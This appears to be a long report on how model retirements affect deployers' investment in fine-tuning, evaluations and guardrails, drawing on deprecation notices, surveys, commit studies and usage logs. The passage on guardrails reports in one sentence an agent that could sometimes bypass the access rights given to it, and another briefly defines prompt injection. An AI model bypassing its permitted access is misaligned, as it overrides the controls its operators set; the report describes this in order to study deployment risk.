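OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model, but it used to let some run longer. According to its list in *Deprecation notice*, fine-tuned versions of the June 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo ran until October 23, 2026, more than two years after the base model was shut down. Microsoft, which sells some of the same models, still lets certain fine-tuned versions run after their base model is retired.

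On Bedrock, AWS stops new fine-tuning of a model as soon as the model's notice period begins, but existing fine-tuned versions keep running until the end date. If the bank discovered a new failure in its tuned assistant during those months, it could not retrain that model and would have to rely on instructions and guardrails until it migrated.

The bank can't always use its saved conversations to tune the replacement. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, on October 23. By August, it was recommending GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement. But in July, according to *Deprecation notice*, the only models outside the shutdown list that customers could fine-tune were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, not GPT-5.4 nano.

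A deployer could have retrained on GPT-4.1 mini instead, but OpenAI will retire that model on January 14, 2027, less than 12 weeks after GPT-4.1 nano. The developer with the fine-tuned Gemini model described a similar gap. This developer ran requests in large batches, but Google's documentation ruled out batch processing for tuned versions of Gemini 3 and later models.

### How OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

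OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

The first stage took effect on the day OpenAI told developers about it, while the most active customers got eight months' notice. Even those customers gain little from the later deadline, because the four models they could still fine-tune are all retired on January 14. A model tuned just before the deadline could be used for little more than a week.

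OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its deprecation notices. It says it retires models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and in some cases because few customers still use them. Developers discussed the closure in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. One suspected that a shortage of computing power was the reason, and another asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted.

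The closure makes any fall in fine-tuning after May 2026 harder to interpret. A new OpenAI customer that does no safety tuning may never have had the option, however long it expected its model to last. The 60-day rule also made waiting riskier. In the theory described earlier, a firm that waits can still invest later, but a bank that stopped using its tuned model for two months that spring would have lost access to training.

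### The end of Evals and stored prompts

On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close two tools that deployers used for the more portable kinds of customization. Evals let customers store test cases, run them on a model and score the answers. Reusable prompts were instructions that customers stored with OpenAI instead of in their own software. OpenAI made existing evaluations read-only at the end of October, and in November it still gave November 30 as the closing date for both tools.

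In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) presents the change as a move to a more flexible tool but does not explain why it is closing the old one. Promptfoo is an open-source program that reads an evaluation from a file. A deployer can keep that file with the rest of its code and run the tests on its own computers.

Deployers following the guide move each evaluation by hand. They copy the prompts, choice of model, test cases and passing criteria into a Promptfoo file, run the evaluation again, and check the results. OpenAI warns that text-similarity scores may differ from those on the old platform. It also advises deployers to check any grader they rebuild, especially one that uses a language model, before relying on it to detect regressions.

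The guide seems to have gone through more than one version. In *Deprecation notice*, a separate forum thread about Evals, a developer named cboisen was looking for a button the guide had mentioned for exporting an evaluation ready to run in Promptfoo, but could only find an export that produced a data file. Another user explained that such a file holds the results of a finished run and lacks the information needed to run the test again.

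Losing Evals is much less serious for the bank than losing its test cases. The case about the husband's balance and the rule for passing it are a few lines of text, which work as well in Promptfoo as in Evals. The bank would lose them only if it had no other copy and nobody saved them before the platform closed. After the move to Promptfoo, the suite no longer depends on OpenAI's platform, which may make it easier to use with another provider's models.

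Moving still takes work, and deployers on GPT-5 had to change their testing tool at about the same time as they needed it to check a new model, because OpenAI retires GPT-5 just 11 days after the planned closure of Evals. If its score dropped, the bank might not know whether the new model or the rebuilt grader was the cause. It could find out by running the Promptfoo version on GPT-5 first, but only while GPT-5 was still available. In the earlier formula, a change of tool adds a refitting cost that would arise even if the model never changed.

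Stored prompts are simpler to move. OpenAI tells customers to put the text into their application code, so the wording survives intact.

### Deadlines and deployers' decisions

Retirement schedules don't show how deployers responded. A bank whose model was due to be shut down in six months might have tuned it anyway, skipped the tuning because too little time remained, or never looked up the date. The schedules also don't show how long the bank had expected the model to last when it decided what to build.

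Even a comparison of customization on long-lived and short-lived models could mislead, because deployers' choices may affect how long a model lasts. Databricks considers a model's popularity and production use when it sets a retirement date, and OpenAI has retired models whose use was declining. If deployers with heavily customized systems are slow to leave a model, their continued use could delay its retirement. Long-lived models would then have more customization even if nobody had considered how long a model would last when deciding whether to invest in customizing it.

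Deployers had no reason to expect OpenAI's shortened notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so studying its effects avoids part of this problem. Researchers with access to deployers' records could check whether the affected organizations later cut back on tests and tuning more than similar organizations whose models kept the usual notice.

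## What surveys and interviews of deployers show

Researchers have asked deployers directly how they respond to model turnover, because providers' schedules show only how long each version lasts. The most detailed accounts come from Pan and colleagues, who studied AI agents (systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps) between April and November 2025. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and separately surveyed 306 people online who build agents. Of those 306, 86 worked on an agent that already had real users, in production or a pilot.

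The paper's abstract puts interview and survey results side by side, which makes them easy to confuse. The 70% figure for agents that run on untuned models comes from the interviews (14 of 20 teams). The 74% figure for human evaluation comes from the survey, where every question was optional and only 31 people answered that one. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams belonged to established companies, while the survey reached people through conferences, an online course and social media.

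### Why most teams did not fine-tune

The interviews are better evidence on fine-tuning than the survey, because none of the survey's core questions covered it. The table shows how many of the 20 teams support each statement.

| What teams reported | Interviewed teams |
|---|---|
| Use models without further training | 14 |
| Use supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) | 5 |
| Use a model trained further by reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) | 1 |
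| Don't use supervised fine-tuning yet but are strongly interested | 3 |
| Find that existing models already meet their needs | 2 |
| Find fine-tuning fragile or costly to repeat when models change | No count given |
| Run old models beside new ones because upgrades can break workflows | 1 identified |
| Evaluate without a benchmark set | 15 |

Pan and colleagues' most relevant statement on turnover is that fine-tuning is brittle to model upgrades. They don't say how many of the 20 teams reported this, so it could be anywhere from a couple to most of them. They add that practitioners default to prompting closed models because prompts hold up better through upgrades and need fewer examples. The count of 14 is also slightly uncertain, because one chart of these cases groups teams that did not disclose their methods with teams that did not tune.

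The interviewers' outline of 11 topics did not include model upgrades. Teams that mentioned upgrades may well have done so unprompted while explaining their design, which would make the concern more believable than if they had selected it on a survey form. But teams that didn't mention upgrades may still have been concerned about them, because the interviewers may never have asked. Cost was the ninth topic, among those that interviewers covered only if time allowed, so the interviews may understate how often the price of tuning deterred teams.

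A team can also have several of these reasons at once. If an untuned model already does most of the job, tuning adds little, and a short model life can then be enough to rule it out. In the earlier formula, suppose tuning costs $40,000 and doesn't carry over to the next model. Whether models last 12 months or six, tuning is worth doing if it saves the bank $10,000 a month and not if it saves $2,000. The shorter model life changes the decision only if the saving is between about $3,700 and $7,100 a month. A team that blames upgrades may be in this range, or it may have had too little to gain even if models lasted longer.

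The five teams that use supervised fine-tuning build agents for specific businesses, where company-specific knowledge improves results. Customer-support agents, for example, benefit from tuning on a company's products and policies, which is close to what the bank would want. Three of the five teams consider tuning essential, and the other two do it only for large clients whose requirements justify the extra cost. These teams presumably faced much the same pace of model releases as the others, so a greater need for tuning seems to explain their choice better than slower turnover does.

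Pan and colleagues do not report how long each team expected its model to last, and a team that tunes an open-weight model can keep it as long as it likes. One team tuned such a model and ran it on the company's own processors, but it did so because using a commercial model at high volume was expensive. Across the three teams with open-weight models, Pan and colleagues cite cost and rules against sharing data as reasons, but not the ability to keep a version running.

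### Work that locks onto one model

Pan and colleagues' wording suggests that several teams keep old models running beside new ones because their prompts and evaluations are tied to one model. The paper identifies only one such team, which builds an agent that assists with software development from start to finish.

The prospect of replacement had not stopped this team from investing, since it had evidently built enough around its old models to make leaving them difficult. Its response matches the theory that managers who expect progress should keep existing equipment longer. The case also suggests that less of an evaluation can carry over to a new model than the 90% in the earlier examples, at least when the graders or passing criteria depend on one model's habits.

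Prompts can grow into a large investment without anyone planning it. The interviews suggest that the longest prompts built up over time, as teams added guardrails, exceptions, company policies and instructions specific to their field. If the bank's staff add a sentence after each failure, they never have to decide whether the model will last long enough to justify months of work. Each sentence takes little effort and helps immediately. Expected turnover should therefore discourage this kind of customization much less than it discourages tuning projects, even if the finished prompt works poorly on the next model.

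### Fine-tuning among smaller firms

*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports a much larger survey of 1,048 people who build with AI. About 68% of them worked at organizations with fewer than 100 people, and founders and chief technology officers were the largest group, at 23%. Yaron is a partner at Amplify Partners, an investment firm that backs companies selling to AI engineers, and ran the survey with two software companies, Notion and Vercel.

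Of the respondents, 48% had no fine-tuning pipeline (the tools and routine for tuning models repeatedly), the highest figure for any of the eight parts of an AI system that the survey covered. Only 17% used an open-weight model that their own team had fine-tuned. Notion's account of the same survey, *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, reports that 26% used fine-tuning to adapt their product's behavior, compared with 80% who used prompting.

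The figures for open-weight models give a rough check on whether model retirement discourages tuning. Amplify Partners reports that 45% of respondents used open-weight models and 17% had tuned one. The remaining 28%, or about three in five open-weight users, had not tuned any. A provider can't withdraw weights that a deployer has already downloaded, so forced retirement is unlikely to be the reason for most of these respondents. Some may have rented the model from a host that could retire it, and others may have expected to switch to a better open-weight model soon.

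A year earlier, *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) found that 41% of respondents fine-tuned the models they used, most often to make them more accurate. More than half updated their models at least monthly, and 17% did so weekly. Retirements can't explain such frequent updates, because most of the models in the earlier table lasted a year or more. These respondents must have been choosing to upgrade, so a product can stop using a model long before the provider retires it.

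If the bank replaced its model every month and lost all of its tuning each time, tuning that saves $10,000 a month would be worth only about $10,000. Yet in a group where most respondents updated their models monthly, two in five fine-tuned. The published results do not show how many respondents did both. A respondent with several products might also update a different one each month, so that each product stays on the same model for half a year.

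The share of respondents who fine-tune appears to have fallen from 41% to 26% in a year. This is weak evidence of a decline, because Yaron surveyed different people and the 2026 question covered only techniques for adapting a product's behavior. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users nine days before the 2026 survey opened, but this can't explain much of the difference, since organizations that were already fine-tuning could continue.

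Respondents to the 2026 survey also named up to three considerations in choosing a model for production. Accuracy was the most common, at 67%, followed by cost and the ability to use tools, at 53% each. Only 10% named support for fine-tuning or other customization. The list had no option for how long the provider would keep the model available, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of whether respondents worried that their customization work would not last.

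In Yaron's survey, cost regularly limited how ambitiously 40% of respondents used AI, and sometimes did so for another 36%. These figures are weak evidence that cost matters more than turnover, because Yaron asked about AI use in general, and much of that cost comes from running models. High running costs can even be a reason to fine-tune, as they were for a team that Pan and colleagues found using its company's own processors.

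### Why deployers have few reusable tests

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 worked without a benchmark set, a fixed collection of test cases. They relied on experts' opinions or on A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a system. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable public benchmarks and the difficulty of creating new ones, not to model upgrades. If turnover were the main obstacle to customization, benchmark sets should be common, because they should keep more of their value through a model change than tuned weights do.

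In the 2026 survey, 46% of respondents had built or were building their own evaluations, and 29% had none. Most of the rest had bought a tool or were thinking of switching between building and buying. But only 27% used golden datasets, which are fixed test cases with approved answers. Manual review, including informal "vibe checks," was the most common method, at 61%, and 11% had no formal process.

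*AI Engineering & LLMs*, a survey by DataTalks.Club, a community of data and AI practitioners, found even less testing. Of its respondents, 38% evaluated outputs manually, 17% did so automatically, and 31% did not evaluate them systematically. Evaluation and reliability was still the most commonly named challenge, at 79%. The published results don't include a sample size, and more than half of the people surveyed had not started building applications on language models, so the percentages may rest on few answers.

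Large companies have trouble with evaluation too. Nahar and colleagues studied teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to the summary in *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), those teams spent about 77% of their testing effort on manual work, and only 36% had proper ways to evaluate their systems. A shortage of staff or money at small firms therefore does not fully explain the problem.

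Manual review could be a response to turnover, because it needs little upfront investment. Suppose the bank pays staff $3,000 a month to read a sample of conversations and could replace them with a $30,000 automatic grader. Ignoring discounting, the grader pays for itself after ten months. If the bank expected to rebuild it for a new model after six months, keeping the staff would be cheaper. The bank's records would then show no investment in automated evaluation, even though people were checking the assistant every day.

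Van der Maden and colleagues offer a different explanation for the reliance on manual review. They interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on models accessed through a provider. Twelve began with informal checks, and one called them an irreplaceable first line of evaluation. The researchers argue that teams may need this kind of judgment because a model's answers vary and users disagree about what counts as a good one. If so, manual review would remain common even if models stopped changing.

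The main finding of these interviews is that 17 of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the paper calls the results-actionability gap. Sometimes the result was too vague. One team learned that a user found its chatbot patronizing but could not tell whether to change the instructions, the persona or the length of the answers. In other cases the score was precise but its cause was unclear. If the bank's assistant gave the wrong overdraft fee in a third of its tests, the fault could be in its instructions, in the search that finds the fee list, or in the model.

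Some organizations had not decided what they would do about a bad result. One participant asked whether the company would withdraw its product if it scored poorly on "groundedness" (how well answers stick to the source documents), and nobody answered. Another said evaluations came late in development, when colleagues preferred to launch and deal with the problems later. Such an organization gets little monthly benefit from tests (b in the earlier formula), so even a large fall in turnover might not make more testing worthwhile.

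Model changes can still make this problem worse. Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time and measure the effect, but a new model can change how every other part of the system behaves. They also suggest that rapid progress in models makes it harder to settle on a standard for success. This is their interpretation, and they do not say how many participants mentioned it.

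The study also offers some evidence that tests are worth keeping. One team saved weeks by maintaining its evaluation materials, while others started again with each project. A participant from that team said informal checks helped them decide what to do when the next model came out. Only six of the 19 practitioners described documenting their methods for later use. The study did not measure how much time documentation saves when a model changes, so it only weakly supports Anthropic's claim about faster upgrades.

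### Guardrails and human approval

Controls outside the model are much more common than fine-tuning or golden datasets. In the 2026 survey, 73% of respondents used human approval to manage their agents, 60% limited which tools or data an agent could reach, and 40% ran agents in sandboxes, where mistakes can't affect live systems. Only 3% relied mostly on prompting. Human approval, access limits and sandboxes should largely carry over to a new model, although reviewers may have to learn which mistakes to look for.

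The interviews by Pan and colleagues show the same preference. Six teams let their agents read information but not change anything, and three used sandboxes or simulations. One team built its own layer of software between the agent and the company's live tools. Another gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could sometimes bypass them.

This pattern fits the prediction that turnover pushes deployers toward work that survives a model change. But the teams described these limits as ways to manage security risks, and the limits would be useful even if models never changed. For example, the bank's login check blocks every balance request from someone who hasn't logged in, whereas tuning only makes the assistant less likely to reveal a balance. Deployers also have another reason to add controls, because agents have become more powerful. According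 to Yaron, among teams that use agents, the share whose agents can change data rose from 52% in 2025 to 89% in 2026.

Only 15% of respondents named safety or policy violations when asked what they monitor in production, but that figure is easy to misread. According to Notion, the question asked what respondents monitor "most closely" and allowed up to three answers. A bank that checked every conversation for violations but paid closer attention to accuracy, cost and customer satisfaction would not be counted in the 15%. In answer to a separate question, 15% said they used red-teaming to evaluate their systems. Neither result shows whether respondents would do more monitoring or red-teaming if their models were replaced less often.

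### Large and regulated firms

The bank would have more staff and stricter rules than most respondents to the AI Engineering Survey. The closest survey of firms like it is *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) by Cleanlab, which sells software for making AI systems more reliable. It draws on 95 engineering leaders with AI in production. Among the regulated enterprises, 70% rebuilt their "AI agent stack" every three months or faster. Cleanlab argues that with each rebuild, teams lose continuity in how their systems behave, a problem its own products are meant to address.

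An agent stack includes the model, frameworks, interfaces and the software that coordinates an agent's steps, so a firm could rebuild much of it without changing models. If the figure is right, the rest of the stack may often change faster than the model, since even Microsoft's shorter schedule gives its main GPT models 12 months. The bank would then have to adapt some of its tests and guardrails several times during one model's life. If the provider promised to keep the model available for longer, that would protect the bank's tuned weights, but not work that depended on the old framework.

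Surveys by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggest that large firms are slower to change the model itself. The firm's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that many of OpenAI's large customers still use earlier models, often because they adopted them early and the models "work well enough." For these customers, a model's useful life may depend more on when the provider retires it than on when a better one comes out.

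The previous survey, by a16z (2025), covered 100 chief information officers in 15 industries. SaaStr's *Enterprise AI Spending Is Growing 75% a Year* quotes one leader as saying that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time. This leader's organization had customized its prompts for one provider's models despite frequent new releases, and that investment became a reason to change models less often.

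The later survey also offers some evidence that newer models reduce the need for customization. Fifty-four percent of respondents said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI, and they cited less prompt engineering as one of the benefits. But less work on prompts in general does not mean less need for safety instructions, since the bank would still have to supply its own rules to a better model.

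Some large firms have instead built specialized models. The research firm Forrester's examples in *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* include Thomson Reuters, which introduced a model trained on legal, tax and regulatory content, and the insurer Travelers, which announced one for underwriting analysis. The legal AI company Harvey released a model with further training on expert legal data. Rapid progress in general models evidently did not deter these firms. But they wanted expertise in a field, not safety, and a list of launches leaves out any firm that considered a similar project and dropped it.

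### How far stated reasons can go

Low investment alone doesn't show which of the four rival answers is right. A deployer with no tuned model might expect a replacement soon, already be satisfied with its model, or lack the money or skill to tune one. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave the first two reasons. A deployer without a test set might not know what it would do with the results, as was true of many participants in the study by van der Maden and colleagues.

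The samples could bias the answer in either direction. Pan and colleagues focused on agents with real users, so their main results would miss teams that abandoned a project because a model change ruined months of work. That could make turnover look less harmful than it is. Van der Maden and colleagues note that they may have missed teams that had given up on formal evaluation. On the other hand, people who follow AI closely enough to answer these surveys may upgrade more often than a typical organization, which would give them more reason to complain about turnover.

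The reasons deployers give also don't measure how much model turnover affects their choices. An engineer may find it easier to tell an interviewer that tuning breaks with each upgrade than to admit that nobody on the team knew how to tune a model. Even a frank engineer can only guess what the team would have done with a model guaranteed for two years. These answers show that some deployers consider upgrades when choosing between tuning and prompting, but not how many would have chosen differently if models lasted longer.

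None of these surveys appears to have asked deployers how long they expected their model to last and how that affected their spending. A survey could adapt the randomized test described earlier by giving all respondents the same imaginary project but varying how long the model is guaranteed to remain available. Respondents would then divide a budget among tuning, tests and guardrails. Researchers would still need records from working systems to learn whether deployers actually spend this way.

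## What traces of deployed systems show

Deployers may not handle model changes the way they tell interviewers they do. The code changes they make when a model is retired, and logs of which models their systems use, show their behavior more directly. Nobody collected these records to measure safety investment, but they help show how long customization lasts and whether deployers prepare for a change of model.

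### How Kim found the migrations

Developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, save changes to a project as commits, each with a short message. Kim searched for commits whose messages paired the name of a retired model with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate," and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim then compared the messages with official retirement dates from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A commit counted as a match if it named a model on the list and used a verb such as "replace" or "upgrade," unless the project was switching to the retiring model rather than away from it. This left 5,139 matches, of which 3,933 involved a model or interface that the provider had already shut down.

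Keyword matching produces errors, so two coders read 300 of the matched commits, split evenly among the three providers and between early and late changes. They judged 62% to be genuine migrations. The rest updated a list of models, moved onto the model rather than off it, or mentioned it for other reasons. Genuine migrations were less common among the early commits, so counting every match would overstate how well prepared developers were.

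Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by the share that the coders found genuine. In the full set, 72 of every 100 matching commits came after the retirement date and 28 came before. If 75% of the late commits and 43% of the early ones were genuine (rates invented for this example), 54 late and 12 early migrations would remain, and the late share would be 82%. Kim's estimate, which uses separate rates for each provider, is also 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

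### What late migration means

The abstract of Kim's paper says these late migrations came after the application had started to fail, but the hand-coders classed only 40% of the genuine ones as production repairs. They classed 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault and 14% as tidying of model lists. If the sample is typical, repairs after retirement made up about a third of all genuine migrations (40% of 82%). Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and only cleaned up the code later.

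The median migration still came 39 days after retirement, and only 27% of the late ones came within a month. The bank could hardly leave its assistant broken for that long, but an outage does less harm to the many open-source projects that have no paying customers. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones, but Kim measured popularity by GitHub stars, which reflect how many developers like a project rather than how many people depend on it.

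In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the failure was hard to notice because the application had hidden the error, for example by returning an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A hidden error could be dangerous in a guardrail. If a bank's filter for outgoing messages ran on a retired model and its code treated an error as approval, every message would pass.

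Late migration is weak evidence that turnover discourages investment, because the prospect of a replacement can deter only deployers who expect one. Several developers learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail. They may have invested too little in tests, but not because they expected the model to disappear. Others may have known the date and waited because the change would take a few minutes. The delay does not show what either group would have built for a longer-lived model.

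### Does longer notice help?

Late migration was most common among users of Anthropic's models, at 89%, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic also gave shorter notice than OpenAI for most of the models in the study. The table shows some individual retirements. Kim did not correct the shares in it for false matches.

| Model or interface | Notice in days | Commits after retirement |
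|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

In Kim's regression, doubling the notice period is associated with about 60% lower odds of a late migration. For example, if 90% of developers would otherwise migrate late, the estimate implies that 78% would do so with twice the notice.

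The one-year case strongly influences the overall pattern, but it involved the retirement of an interface, the Assistants API, rather than a model. Developers had to rewrite part of their application to leave it, which gave them a reason to plan that they would not have had if they were only changing a model name. There was also little time to observe late migrations, because the interface shut down on August 26, 2026, and Kim's data end in September. If only 27% of its late migrations had happened by then, as with other retirements after a month, the eventual late share would be about 38% rather than 14%.

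Without that case, the link is much weaker. For the other 11 retirements with a known notice period, Kim's figures give a rank correlation of about −0.3, where −1 would mean that longer notice always went with fewer late migrations. The regression is less precise than its sample of more than 2,000 commits suggests, because notice length varies only between about a dozen retirements. Differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers could also explain part of the pattern.

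Google's postponement of the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown is closer to an experiment. In the four weeks after the announcement, migrations fell from 28.5 to 23.5 a week, and they did not jump when Google retired the model in June. Kim could not tell whether Google had shut the model down gradually or whether few of the projects relied on it. The episode suggests that a movable deadline has little effect on when developers migrate. It doesn't show whether the extra two months led anyone to write more tests.

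### Few signs of new testing

The most relevant evidence on investment is how often developers did more than replace the model's name. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, 11% of the code changes added an assertion (a line that checks a result) or an evaluation line, and about 8% of commits changed a prompt. Kim concludes that retirements lead to far more renaming than measurement.

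These percentages do not show how many projects had tests. A team that ran a good evaluation suite on the new model and saw no regressions could change one line of code, and so could a team with no tests. Companies may also keep their test cases outside the code they publish, and human review leaves no trace. Kim found the mentions of testing by keyword, and the two coders did not check them. An added assertion might test ordinary software rather than the model's behavior.

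Standing test suites appear to be much more common than new ones. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars and found evaluations, benchmarks or tests resembling red-teaming in 78 of them. Kim's sample included projects with no stars, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But they are far enough apart to show that commit messages are a poor guide to how much testing a project has.

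Dai and colleagues also found that guardrails were widespread. Of 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 required some form of approval or authorization and 103 used sandboxes. Some projects had tests for these controls. For example, the developers of browser-use, a tool that lets an agent operate a web browser, check that the agent can't open prohibited sites. Such a test should work with any model, because the block is in the code.

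Only eight of the 157 projects had tests for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent, or for similar attacks. Their results are more likely to depend on the model. Developers seem to favor controls that carry over to new models, as in the surveys, though security concerns could again explain the preference. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control existed, not whether it worked.

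Developers who had been through one model retirement did not migrate noticeably earlier for the next. Among the 85 projects Kim found that had been through at least two retirements, the share of late migrations was 73% for the first retirement and the same for later ones, though the data are consistent with a rise or fall of 13 percentage points. Migrations after the first did come sooner after the shutdown, at a median of 22 days instead of 45, so these developers may have learned to make repairs faster but not to prepare for a shutdown.

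Few projects invested in making the next model migration easier. About 4% added an abstraction layer, which lets an application switch models without changes throughout its code, and another 3% already had one. Projects that already had a layer needed fewer changes than those that added one, but 70% of their migrations were still late.

### How much code had to change

Most migrations were small. Kim sorted applications by the features visible in their code changes:

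| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The 693-line figure is less certain than the others. Among the genuine migrations the coders checked by hand, prompt-only applications needed a median of 7 added lines, while the medians for the other three types ranged from 224 to 411. Only 181 hand-checked migrations had the necessary data. If about 2% of these involved fine-tuning, as in the full set, the hand-checked figure for tuned models is based on three or four cases.

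Kim attributes the extra work to the loss of the tuned weights. The loss probably explains some of the work, but retraining a model on saved conversations need not take hundreds of lines of new code. Applications with tuned models may be larger, or their developers may have made other improvements in the same commit.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of cost, because little of what the bank would spend on tuning would appear in its code. Line counts may also overstate developer time, since 43% of all the matched commits listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. The table supports the earlier theory's ranking, in which tuned models cost more to replace than prompts, but it can't be used to estimate the refitting cost in dollars.

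Developers of fine-tuned applications had more work ahead of them but were only slightly more likely to move early. They moved late in 65% of cases, compared with 73% for prompt-only applications, and neither figure corrects for false matches. If developers had carefully weighed how much work a forced migration would take, those facing the largest changes should have started much sooner. This makes it less likely that they carefully considered how long the model would last when they decided to fine-tune.

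When projects did move, they rarely left their provider. Of the 2,236 migrations with a named destination, 8% went to a different provider and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Projects whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than the others. Some provider-specific work, such as a bank's approval of a supplier's privacy terms, can therefore outlast the model that prompted it.

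### Why old models stay in use

Most of the projects above changed models because they had to. Usage logs also cover voluntary changes, and they come from organizations more like the bank. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (April 2026) uses data from more than a thousand customers of its software for monitoring AI systems. In the first month after Claude Sonnet 4.6 was released, 17% of these organizations used it. But in March 2026, 19% still used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier.

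These shares count every organization that used a model at all. An organization that tried Sonnet 4.6 on a new project but left its main product on GPT-4o would appear in both figures. More than 70% of the organizations used at least three models. GPT-4o was also the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined that month, so forgotten test systems alone don't explain its continued use.

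OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but did not change the API, the service that deployers' software uses, and developers kept using the model (OpenAI, 2026). A consumer product can therefore lose a model long before deployers have to replace it.

The contrast with the frontier, the most capable models available at a given time, is large. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many providers' models. The leading model usually held first place for only a few months. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had been on the market ten months earlier.

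Market shares can change this fast without individual deployers replacing their models. Total use was growing, and new applications tend to start on new models. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, its use grew without an obvious drop in the use of its rivals. But as developers adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost the same amount as use of the newer model rose.

Many deployers also do not need the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues compared models using an index of benchmark scores. The best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of usage went to models scoring about 0.6 or lower. Developers of programming tools moved to new models faster than those working on trivia and marketing. The bank's card-fee assistant may be more like the trivia and marketing applications. Once a model answers card-fee questions reliably, the bank has little reason to repeat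 all its tests for a new model that is better at mathematics.

In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's cloud, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of the others put over 90% of their usage into one model, and the researchers interpret the rest as experimentation. This is consistent with deployers trying each new release but rarely moving their main systems. Deployers can still move quickly, however. The share of firms using the two most popular earlier models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

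The value of the bank's investment depends much more on how often the bank changes models than on how often better ones come out. Suppose a better model comes out every three months but the bank changes models every 20 months on average. In the earlier formula, with savings of $10,000 a month and no carry-over, tuning would be worth about $29,000 if the bank changed models at every release, but about $167,000 at its actual pace. A bank that assumed it would change at every release could reject tuning that would pay for itself several times over.

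The usage logs can also fail to show version changes when deployers use a floating name, or alias, such as "gpt-4o." *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes this as a coding fault because developers can't trace a result to one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only two of nine providers published a central list of which snapshot each alias stood for. An organization that appears to have kept one model for two years may have used several versions of it, and these changes would not show up in Kim's commits either.

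Logs reveal little about customization itself. Datadog estimates that system prompts, the standing instructions sent with each request, made up 69% of the text its customers sent to models. These instructions include policies, safety rules and directions for using tools. The figure shows that deployers rely heavily on written instructions, but it does not measure how much work went into them, because a prompt written once counts again each time the software sends it.

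Customization may be one reason old models stay in use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, followed groups of users who started with a model in the same month. About 40% of those who took up Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups. According to the study, these users stayed because the models were the first to handle certain tasks, and the users then built their systems around them.

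That explanation is plausible, but the study did not observe what users had built. Some may have stayed because the model was cheap or because nobody had time to test another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found similar persistence among open-weight models, with Qwen2.5-72B still in use after newer Qwen models came out. According to the paper, proving inertia would require following the same users through each release.

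If customization ties deployers to a model, comparing loyal users with frequent switchers would be misleading, because the loyal users' tests and tuning would be part of the reason they stayed. Comparing long-lived models with short-lived ones would be misleading in the same way.

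## Experiments on whether vetting results hold for the next version

When the bank moves its assistant to a new model, it has to decide how much of its earlier testing still counts. A test has three parts that can carry over separately. The test case is the question, such as the one about the husband's balance. The scoring method is the rule for passing and whoever or whatever applies it, which may be a staff member, a few lines of code or another model. The verdict is the result for one model version, such as passing 49 of 50 attempts.

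Researchers can measure how well a verdict on one version predicts the next by running identical tests on successive models.

### How many verdicts change

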